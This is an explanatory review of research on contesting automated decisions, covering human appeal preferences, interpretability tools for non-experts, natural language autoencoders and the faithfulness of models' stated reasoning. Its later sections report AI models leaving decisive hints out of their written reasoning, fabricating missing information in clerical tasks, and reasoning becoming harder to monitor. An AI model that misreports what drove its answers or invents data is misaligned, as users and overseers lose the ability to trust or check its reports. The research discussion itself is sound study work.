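Participants generally preferred a human reviewer because they thought a person could handle unclear cases and change the result. They wanted someone who would listen, not a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Many also expected the reviewer to be an expert in AI, which would make the job hard to fill.

A few participants described the process as a fight. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. They also liked the idea of support from other people in the same position, especially for challenging the system as a whole. For example, twenty wrongly flagged neighbours could make a good case that the system is unfair to their street, which one owner couldn't tell from her own case.

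Participants also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for the time an objection would take. One suggested that the city contact people and discuss the case before sending any warning, so that officials could catch mistakes.

All this would cost money, and Yurrita and colleagues point out that public bodies have limited staff. What a city saves by automating its first decisions may not be enough for reviews. If officials can't supervise the system effectively or give people a proper hearing, they think the city might have to stop using it.

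### Questions about what a system is for

People ask different questions when they are judging a whole system. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) had 24 people with little or no AI experience decide whether a system should be put into use. Half considered an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, and half a wristband that detects when an older person falls. The participants included jobseekers, retired people and professionals such as job counsellors and care workers.

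Participants could question a researcher for two 15-minute periods. In the second, they also had a list of questions from AI developers and designers. The researchers sorted all the participants' questions into a catalogue.

| Category | Example | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details | What mistakes is the system likely to make? | 187 |
| Use in practice | How does it fit into existing structures? | 89 |
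| Context | What is the intention of deploying it? | 69 |
| Data | Where do the training data come from? | 43 |

The technical questions seem to dominate, but participants raised many of them, and most of the questions about data, only after seeing the experts' list. The questions about context and practical use were additions to that list. Jobseekers and counsellors asked who was responsible for the system, whether they would still be able to talk to each other properly and how someone could correct a result. One jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

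The answers made 9 of the 24 participants more confident in their vote. But self-rated understanding rose for only 4 and fell for 6, including one who realized how little they understood by talking about the system.

These participants probably asked so much about the system's purpose because they were voting on it, not defending themselves against an accusation. The holiday-rental participants mostly wanted to settle their own cases. The catalogue is therefore a better guide to what people need to challenge the system than to what they need to appeal one decision. Neither study suggests that a list of weights would be enough for a challenge or an appeal.

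### Justifications as well as descriptions

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that most explanations lack the justifications people need. People tend to see a decision system as acting on behalf of the institution that uses it, so they ask why a result is right as well as how it came about. We do the same with human officials, and care less about their exact thought processes than about whether they can defend their decisions.

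In the loan example, a justification might be "We refuse applicants who score below 15 because more than one in five of them fail to repay." The refused applicant could then ask for the repayment figures or argue that the lender's standard is too strict. If she accepts the standard, she can question whether the lender applied it correctly.

Kolářová and Schmude think justifications would also make institutions more accountable. If an employer publicly promises to ignore race, for instance, applicants can hold it to that promise if its decisions appear biased. They recommend that justifications present several points of view and invite disagreement.

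Its two examples, both about the Austrian employment system, show how much this could differ from what someone who has received a decision letter wants. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that wrong classifications could harm jobseekers, and the other lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development. Every jobseeker would get the same text. It might help citizens decide whether the system should exist, but a jobseeker couldn't use it to show that their score was wrong. But the paper also distinguishes justifications of single decisions from justifications of whole systems, and the first kind is much closer to what the holiday-rental participants asked for.

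General justifications may also discourage people from objecting to unfair decisions. Kolářová and Schmude count it as an advantage that such justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. On the shopping platform described earlier, one sentence about the company's good intentions made customers less likely to contact support. Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that, without factual evidence, an institution could write a justification that satisfies readers while its system discriminates, so they recommend giving both the justification and the evidence. Their position paper doesn't test whether justifications help anyone decide when to object.

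### Asking for an exception

Some people want to challenge a decision even when they accept that it is correct. *A cold, technical decision-maker* reports this from three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared imaginary systems for tasks such as credit scoring and screening job applicants. The more accurate systems offered less explanation, oversight or opportunity to appeal.

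The researchers used the term "negotiability" for the ability to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria. Suppose the loan applicant's debt of 10 is accurate, but she borrowed the money to pay for her child's emergency treatment. She is asking for leniency rather than a correction to her file, and she may have no evidence that she is a better risk than her score suggests. An American participant gave a similar example, in which a child falls out of a tree and the medical bills upset the family's finances.

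Participants thought that only people, not AI, could grant such requests. They also saw advantages in human inconsistency. Two of the Americans agreed that a customer might get different answers from a credit card company at 11 o'clock and at 1 o'clock, and so have a second chance. German participants worried that if every institution used the same system, a person it rejected once would be rejected everywhere. A few people preferred a less accurate system because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn.

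But flexibility favours people who are persuasive or well connected. One participant fondly described a bank manager in the Old West who would lend to someone because he knew the family. The same manager might have turned away a stranger with better finances. The researchers accept that institutions often automate decisions to remove this kind of unfairness. A lender could publish a list of hardships for which it makes exceptions, but people with other hardships still wouldn't get one.

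### Who should review the decision

The wish to negotiate may help explain why people prefer human reviewers. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people want control over a decision because it improves their chances, and that they expect humans to be easier to influence. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers.

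Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study they conducted with a fourth researcher, in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out.

In their experiment with American job seekers, Wang and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a hiring system made participants more likely to choose that system.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
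|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| "Meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

The first and third rows compare other systems with one where AI decides alone. An explanation was worth slightly less than an appeal and less than half as much as having a human decide.

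People don't seem to value appeals only because they correct mistakes. When the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected went from 10% to 30%, the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 3 points in the value participants placed on an appeal. If participants cared only about correcting mistakes, and appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, the rise should have been about 14 points. Appeals would save 5 in 100 qualified applicants at the lower error rate and 15 in 100 at the higher one, and participants valued each percentage-point cut in wrongful rejections at about 1.4 points.

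The result could still fit the idea that participants valued appeals for correcting errors, if they assumed that appeals reverse fewer than about one in ten mistakes. But correcting so few would explain only a small part of the 15.6 points. Participants may have valued an appeal as a sign of respect, or taken it as a hint that the system made fewer errors than its stated rate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

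Participants' choice between two uses of AI suggests that people don't always recognise what would protect them. A human can see every applicant if AI only makes suggestions, but not those rejected by AI that screens applicants first. Yet participants preferred AI that only makes suggestions by just 3 points, and their preference didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. They may have cared mainly that a human was involved somewhere, or they may not have noticed the difference in the short descriptions.

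Studies disagree about whether human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. In the 2023 experiment about Kim's refused loan, human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a later study that did find a positive effect. That study also found that people's views depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Wang and colleagues suggest that results also differ because their experiment specified who made the decision, whereas the bank employee in Kim's case only supervised the system.

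### Appeals on social media

The evidence on appeals is also mixed. Being able to appeal made Kim's bank seem fairer, but Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Yurrita and colleagues, found that offering an appeal did not make social media moderation seem more legitimate. Some users who appealed disputed not only the decisions about their own posts but also the aims of moderation or any use of automation.

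An ordinary appeal can do little about such objections, because a reviewer can decide whether a post broke the platform's rules but usually has no power to change the rules or switch off the software. This may be one reason the appeals disappointed people. A body that represented users could raise these broader complaints with the platform, and Yurrita and colleagues recommend similar collective arrangements for public services.

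### What people want and what helps them win

None of these studies measured whether people who got what they asked for were more likely to win their challenge. Wang and colleagues' participants chose between imaginary systems and gave up nothing to get a safeguard, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. A human reviewer may also defer to the system.

The holiday-rental participants had rented out homes, so they could easily imagine receiving the letter, but all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers found some of them through personal contacts and posters at their own institution. A few admitted they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, but some participants thought of objections to the system only after reading it. Real recipients might therefore raise fewer objections, or ask for less.

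Marginalised people may need other kinds of help. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports research with marginalised people in the United States and India about using public services, from applying to appealing. They needed to know why they had been refused, but this wasn't enough for them to contest the refusal. Some were afraid to object, and some had no access to legal knowledge. The research also questions whether adding a human reviewer is enough to make an automated process accountable.

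The safeguard that protects people best may sometimes be one they value least. Job seekers rank the bias audit last, probably because it gives individuals no way to object. But an applicant rejected because of her race may never suspect it, so she may never use the appeal she values more. An auditor who compares thousands of applications could find the pattern even if she never complains.

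## Can people without training follow an account of a model's internal workings?

With guidance, people without training can use tools that show what happens inside a language model, and some notice interesting things. There is little evidence that these tools help them judge whether a particular output is right.

Most people who imagined challenging a decision had little use for a list of weights, and an account of a model's internal workings is usually far more detailed. But it could describe what happened between an applicant's file and the refusal, which a counterfactual explanation leaves out. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain this by tracing a neural network's outputs to its internal components and computations. Its methods were designed for researchers, but lay people have tried two of them, the logit lens and activation patching.

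### Reading a model's intermediate states

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain both methods with prompts about landmarks. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model works as follows:

1. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model in this example, splits "Colosseum" into four.
2. It converts each token into a long list of numbers.
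3. A series of layers revises each list, drawing on the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, or state.
4. A final step converts the last layer's state into a probability for every token the model knows. Here the most likely next token is "Rome".
5. To write more, the model adds "Rome" to the text and runs again.

The logit lens applies step 4 early, to a state from a middle layer, to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the state for "Tower" at layer 20 gives "France" first and "Paris" third. The predicted words often seem unrelated to the prompt in early layers, then settle on the final answer in later ones.

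These readings are approximate. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear by the last layer, and the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word.

### Testing what a model uses

The logit lens shows what a model's internal state represents, but not whether the output depends on it. Similarly, someone reading a lender's file might see an applicant's name, but if the loan rule ignores names, changing the name would leave her score at 13.

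Activation patching tests for dependence by moving a state from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the states. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the Colosseum prompt. The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one state with the saved state from the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run.

Lincroft and colleagues changed the model's prediction to "Paris" by moving just one state, the layer-20 state for "Tower", to the last part of "Colosseum".

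The same test works on the loan rule. The refused applicant gets 15 points for income and loses 2 for debt, so her score is 13. If we replace her 2-point deduction with the 0 of someone who has no debt, her score rises to 15 and she gets the loan. Replacing her name with that person's changes neither her score nor the decision.

A single patch doesn't show that the model keeps information about the city only in that state, or that the same state matters for other landmarks, so researchers repeat the test across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. If a patch doesn't change the model's answer, the relevant information may be somewhere else, but a beginner could easily conclude that the tool is broken.

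### Philosophy students and the logit lens

Before designing their tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a tutorial on the logit lens, using short pieces of code, and then explored their own questions.

Nine of the ten students who completed this exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One was looking for gender stereotypes and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". A stereotype seemed to appear inside the model but not in its answer. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

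The student was unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from this. One prompt can't show whether the model links other jobs to gender in the same way. The prompt also asked for a female counterpart to "pilot", so the wording itself may have produced the association. Another student tried many variations but got too many graphs to read.

Several students wanted to change an internal state and see whether the output changed, which the logit lens can't do. They understood that a model can represent information without using it, and that they had evidence only of what the model represented.

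The format also caused problems. The tutorial showed its readings as heatmaps, which are grids that use colour to represent numbers, and 10 of the 13 students were at most slightly familiar with them. Some students, mainly those who had been most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as the students judging their own knowledge more accurately.

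Several students had no opinion on whether the method was trustworthy, or trusted it because of who taught the workshop. A refused loan applicant would probably have to rely on an expert in the same way, and the expert might work for the lender.

### An experiment with 61 non-experts

PatchLens, the tool this work produced, runs in a web browser and needs no programming. It shows the logit lens as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Users can click a word to see the alternatives, or drag it onto another prompt's grid to perform a patch.

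Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to use PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 to use the website that Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) present in *Transformer Explainer*. The website teaches the parts of a language model using GPT-2, a small model, and lets people type in text and change settings. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work.

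| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics on which self-ratings exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Mental demand (0 to 10, median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer questions right, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more.

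Several features of the experiment may have favoured Transformer Explainer. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were also more interested in AI from the start. Including six people the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to qualify for the study, reduces the gap to 0.54.

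Both groups did much better than the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that either tool taught them anything. Nobody took the test beforehand, and 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week.

The test also didn't measure how well PatchLens users could interpret a logit-lens reading or the result of a patch, the skill that matters most for reading an account of a model's internal workings. The questions had to be ones that users of either tool could answer, so none required this skill.

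The two groups rated their understanding almost the same, although PatchLens users answered 57% of questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 67%. To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers converted the five-point scale to percentages, counting a rating of 3 as 50%. The conversion is rough, and most topics had only one question, but the pattern resembles the gap between perceived and objective understanding in studies of ordinary explanations.

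PatchLens users overrated themselves most on the three topics where they scored lowest. One of these was the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct, which included a question about what a chatbot produces when asked to explain an answer. The correct response was that the chatbot generates new text, which may sound plausible but isn't a record of its internal steps. Someone who gets this wrong could treat a chatbot's explanation for refusing her as evidence of how it decided.

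The clearest results in favour of PatchLens concern how people used it. They found it less mentally demanding, even though using it takes more work than typing in text or moving a slider. Only 9% complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. However, about a third had trouble operating PatchLens, compared with a tenth for Transformer Explainer. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

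The tools partly explain the difference in prompt writing, since PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. But most PatchLens users wrote prompts beyond the 18 in the tutorial. They usually kept the form of a tutorial question and changed its content. For example, the tutorial showed that a model has no record of earlier conversations by asking it to recall a favourite colour, and one user adapted this to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

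This suggests that lay people can investigate a model if someone shows them what kinds of questions to ask. They may have more trouble inventing a new kind of test, as the philosophy students did.

### Does knowing how language models work help people use them?

There is better evidence that Transformer Explainer teaches people something. Cho and colleagues gave 90 people who knew little about generative AI up to 45 minutes with the website, a blog post or a series of videos. Website users then got 73.3% of seven quiz questions right on average, reliably more than either other group. People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as website users did, but scored no better than people who read the blog post.

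The quiz covered the parts of a language model, including what its attention mechanism does, and how settings affect the choice of the next word. Participants took it immediately afterwards, so its results don't show what they remembered later. They were also unusually motivated, as all had said they wanted to learn how generative AI works, and the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 for signs of inattention or dishonesty. One website user compared the resulting knowledge to "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon".

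Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They assigned 605 people one of four AI topics and gave them an interactive tutorial, a printed-style version of it or no tutorial. Before and afterwards, participants answered questions about what could go wrong in realistic cases and how to prevent it. Scores generally rose for fairness, diversity and how datasets shape results, but for language models, some scores fell in all three groups.

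Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues think the tutorial may have presented the models poorly. Neither idea explains why scores also fell among people who had no tutorial. The second test included new cases, which may have been harder.

Both groups that had a tutorial on language models nevertheless rated their general knowledge of AI higher afterwards. The average rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 among people who used the interactive version. The group without a tutorial showed a smaller rise, which could have been due to chance.

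Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether learning how ChatGPT works helps people reject wrong answers. They gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 pupils read a text that explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed examples of mistakes, and gave tips on writing prompts and checking answers. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

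| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The fall in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Overall, pupils who read the full text correctly accepted or rejected ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Those who read the full text still felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works.

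People who know that a model predicts the next word have a reason to doubt all its answers, but they can't tell from that alone which ones are wrong. The pupils still had to work through the puzzles to find the mistakes. A refused applicant who learned in general terms how a lender's model works would be in a similar position.

The experiment was small, and pupils spent only about four minutes on the text. Longer training may help more. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft and colleagues contrast the experiment with *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging a language model's responses.

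### Showing people a summary of a model's state

Most people would find a simple summary easier to use than a grid of words. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested such a summary with 80 people who each wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a chart of traits, such as empathy or flattery, that the chatbot was likely to show based on the model's internal state.

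To measure empathy, the researchers first had the model answer questions under instructions to be either caring or detached. They averaged the states for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result, b, is a direction that separates caring answers from detached ones. If a is the model's state after it has processed a participant's instructions, the empathy score is:

score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

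The score measures how far a extends in the direction of b. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but if each had only two, with a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0), the score would be (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 3.

People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they didn't revise their instructions more often, end up with noticeably different chatbots, or feel more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Their trust in the chatbot was higher after using it (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). Karny and colleagues credit the chart for this, but trust did not rise reliably more in that group than in the other during the study.

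Higher trust would have drawbacks anyway, because some of the scores were unreliable. The researchers checked them by writing instructions that called for different amounts of each trait. The intended amount accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for making things up, so the chart was least reliable on whether the chatbot would tell the truth. It did give one participant a useful warning, showing that honesty was not a priority even though the instructions had asked for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

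### Seeing what a model has inferred about oneself

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a situation closer to that of someone affected by a decision. Its tool, TalkTuner, shows people estimates of their own age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which come from simple classifiers the researchers trained on a chatbot's internal states. People can also change an estimate and get a new answer, which, like patching, tests whether the model uses the information.

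The researchers asked 19 people to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across the whole conversation, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the chatbot's estimates of them. One asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less. Even a wrong estimate could be informative. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the display showed that the chatbot had classed him as a woman.

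These participants learned something specific about how a model treated them, which they could not have learned from a general lesson on language models. But nine of the 19 had doctorates, and most were students or researchers. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have found the same biases just by telling an ordinary chatbot that they were a man or a woman.

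Changing an estimate also shows only that the model can use the information, not how much it used it in the original answer. TalkTuner sets the estimate to complete certainty, which may affect the answer more than the model's own, less certain estimate does. The eight-day itinerary doesn't show that a poorer traveller would have got the same answer in an ordinary conversation.

None of these studies asked people to work out from an account of a model's internal workings whether a decision about them was wrong, as a refused loan applicant would have to. Nobody in the TalkTuner study had been refused anything, and participants who disliked an answer could change the setting and get another. The other experiments were even further from a decision about the participant, with people completing sentences, solving puzzles or designing chatbots.

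## Could an account of a model's internal workings become grounds for an appeal?

An account of a model's internal workings is unlikely to be enough to win an appeal today. The tools that generate these accounts still produce fabricated claims, and rerunning the model on a corrected file usually gives a refused applicant better evidence for less money. The accounts seem more useful to an expert deciding what to test.

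The lender's weighted sum has no hidden workings to explain, so suppose the lender replaces it with a language model that reads each applicant's documents and approves or refuses the loan. The refused applicant's file lists a debt of 10, but it also contains a letter from her bank confirming that she has paid it off. Suppose too that the lender lets outsiders inspect the model, so secrecy is not an obstacle.

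### Three tests for a useful account

To help her appeal, an account of what happened inside the model would have to pass three tests:

1. It is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the refusal.
2. She can understand it.
3. It supports a claim that a reviewer must answer, because the claim conflicts with something that binds the lender, such as the law or its own policy.

The account "The model counted a debt of 10, although the bank's letter shows that you owe nothing" would pass all three tests if it were true. But an account can easily pass one test and fail the next. An expert might use activation patching to show that replacing the layer-20 state for one word of the letter turns the refusal into an approval. That finding could be faithful to the model and still mean nothing to the applicant. "The model gave more weight to your income than to your debt" might be both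 true and clear, but no rule forbids that weighting, so a reviewer could accept the account and still uphold the refusal.

An account can also fail the first test and still be useful. If the lender adopts "your debt is too high" as its official reason, the applicant can rebut it with the bank's letter, whether or not the debt caused the refusal. Her case rests on the letter and the lender's commitment to its reason. The lender could still reply that it would have refused her anyway. To answer that, she would need to know what the model would have decided without the debt.

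### Automatic explanations of circuits

Researchers have traditionally worked out by hand what the parts of a neural network do, which is far too slow for individual loan decisions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could do this work instead. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. The researchers used 84 small models built from short programs, so they already knew what each of the 163 components in the circuits did. One circuit, for example, calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are an "x", using one component to mark each "x" and another to average the marks.

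The agent received a circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. It observed each component, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervening on the component, for instance by switching it off. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried again.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
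| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels are the easiest part, because there were only five and an agent that gave every component the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are closer to what an appeal would need, but even the best agent averaged 0.59 on them, with half a point given for a partly correct description. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often at the testing stage, because they planned incompletely, wrote broken code or left questions unresolved.

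Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly. This is encouraging, but other researchers had already found the circuit. Nobody has mapped the components that a language model uses to read a bank's letter and refuse a loan, so there would be no known answer to check the agent's explanation against.

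### Putting internal states into words

Another approach skips the circuit and translates a model's internal state directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns a state h into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the state, producing ĥ. Training rewards texts that lead to a close match. Researchers summarise the result as:

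share of variation recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. If always guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt states gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

They argue that a high score doesn't make the text a true explanation. Suppose the tool produces this text for the loan model: "It is reading a letter about a debt, and it has concluded that the applicant is unreliable." The first half alone may be enough to rebuild the model's internal state. The second half, which is the part the applicant cares about, could then be false without lowering the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies the same gap in the training objective, which scores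 claims equally if they lead to the same rebuilt state.

The argument shows that the score can't confirm that an explanation is correct, not that most explanations are wrong. In a test that Šekrst and Geld describe, removing a true claim from a text harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the pattern was noisy. But all the claims tested were about the model's input, and nobody had tested claims about why the model did something.

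Even claims about the text are often false. In one example from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a passage announced a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The tool's description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, neither of which was in the passage. Anyone with the original text can catch this kind of error, but they can't check a claimed motive the same way.

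Researchers disagree about whether more training leads to more invented details. Šekrst and Geld report that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the rate stayed flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Chen's alternative training method limited this increase while preserving the descriptions' usefulness.

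Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions mostly became vaguer, and the Korean event was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Vague descriptions are less likely to be false, but they give an applicant nothing specific to raise with a reviewer.

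The most relevant error rate comes from a test of whether the tool can detect when a model makes things up. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without saying so. Some of the tool's descriptions of the model's internal state revealed this, with phrases like "mock license records". In honest cases, the test raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. The share of fabrications it caught varied greatly between training runs of the tool.

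Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most of the tool's flags could be false alarms. Suppose the lender's model invents a figure in 5 of 1,000 refusals, and the tool flags 3 of those 5. It would also flag about 10 of the other 995. Only 3 of the 13 flagged refusals would contain an invented figure, so a flag would be poor proof of one, though still a very good reason to check those 13 files first.

Anthropic uses such tools in much this way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and supports monitoring systems the company already runs, but isn't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement concerns catching misbehaving AI, where a false alarm mainly wastes an investigator's time. An appeal body that reversed or upheld decisions based on these descriptions would need them to be even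 more reliable.

### A model's own stated reasons

A lender could avoid translation by asking the model why it refused the loan. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, but it often leaves out factors that affected the answer.

Researchers measure this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

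When the hint was a user's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. In a loan file, a similar hint might be a note from a branch employee who doubts that the applicant will repay. At that rate, the model's reasoning would often omit the note even when it had changed the decision.

An applicant would probably see less than the researchers did. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, the part users normally see. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and nobody asked for a list of influences. The measurements are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

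These experiments used exam questions, but similar gaps appear in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models on hiring, loan approvals and university admissions, looking for details that changed the decision without appearing in the model's reasoning as a factor. It found some, including in hiring. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of simulated immigration decisions, models wrote that gender should not matter but chose women slightly more often when forced to pick between candidates.

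Newer models' reasoning may be harder to follow. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence that a model is a better source of information about itself than an outsider is. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it.

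People's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. It is still reasonable to expect more of a model than of a loan officer, because a lender can change one line of the file and rerun the model under almost exactly the same conditions, while nobody can put a loan officer back in the same state of mind.

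### What internals could add to an appeal

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision: wrong figures, evidence the lender never considered, and disagreement between equally good models. Access to a model's internal workings would help mainly with the first.

An account of a model's internal workings could show that it misread or ignored a document. In a case from Anthropic's research, a calculator gave Claude a wrong result, and Claude reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal state indicated that it was using an answer it had already worked out, and a separate method that traces connections between internal features confirmed this. The same methods might show that the loan model never used the bank's letter. But a model can be right to ignore an input, as Claude was, so the applicant would still have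 to show that the letter was correct and should have changed the result.

Inspecting a model's internals can't reveal evidence that the lender never had. If the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job but didn't send it to the lender, nothing inside the model corresponds to it. Inspection could help later, if she submitted the contract and wanted to know whether the model used it when reassessing her application.

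One model's internals also can't show what other equally good models would decide. Running the same language model repeatedly wouldn't show this either, though if it approved the applicant in 12 of 30 identical runs, the lender would have an embarrassing inconsistency to explain.

Appealing against discrimination is a more promising use, because a model may infer things that an applicant never stated. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own internal states than from the original text. Its states therefore contained information that was missing from its direct answers.

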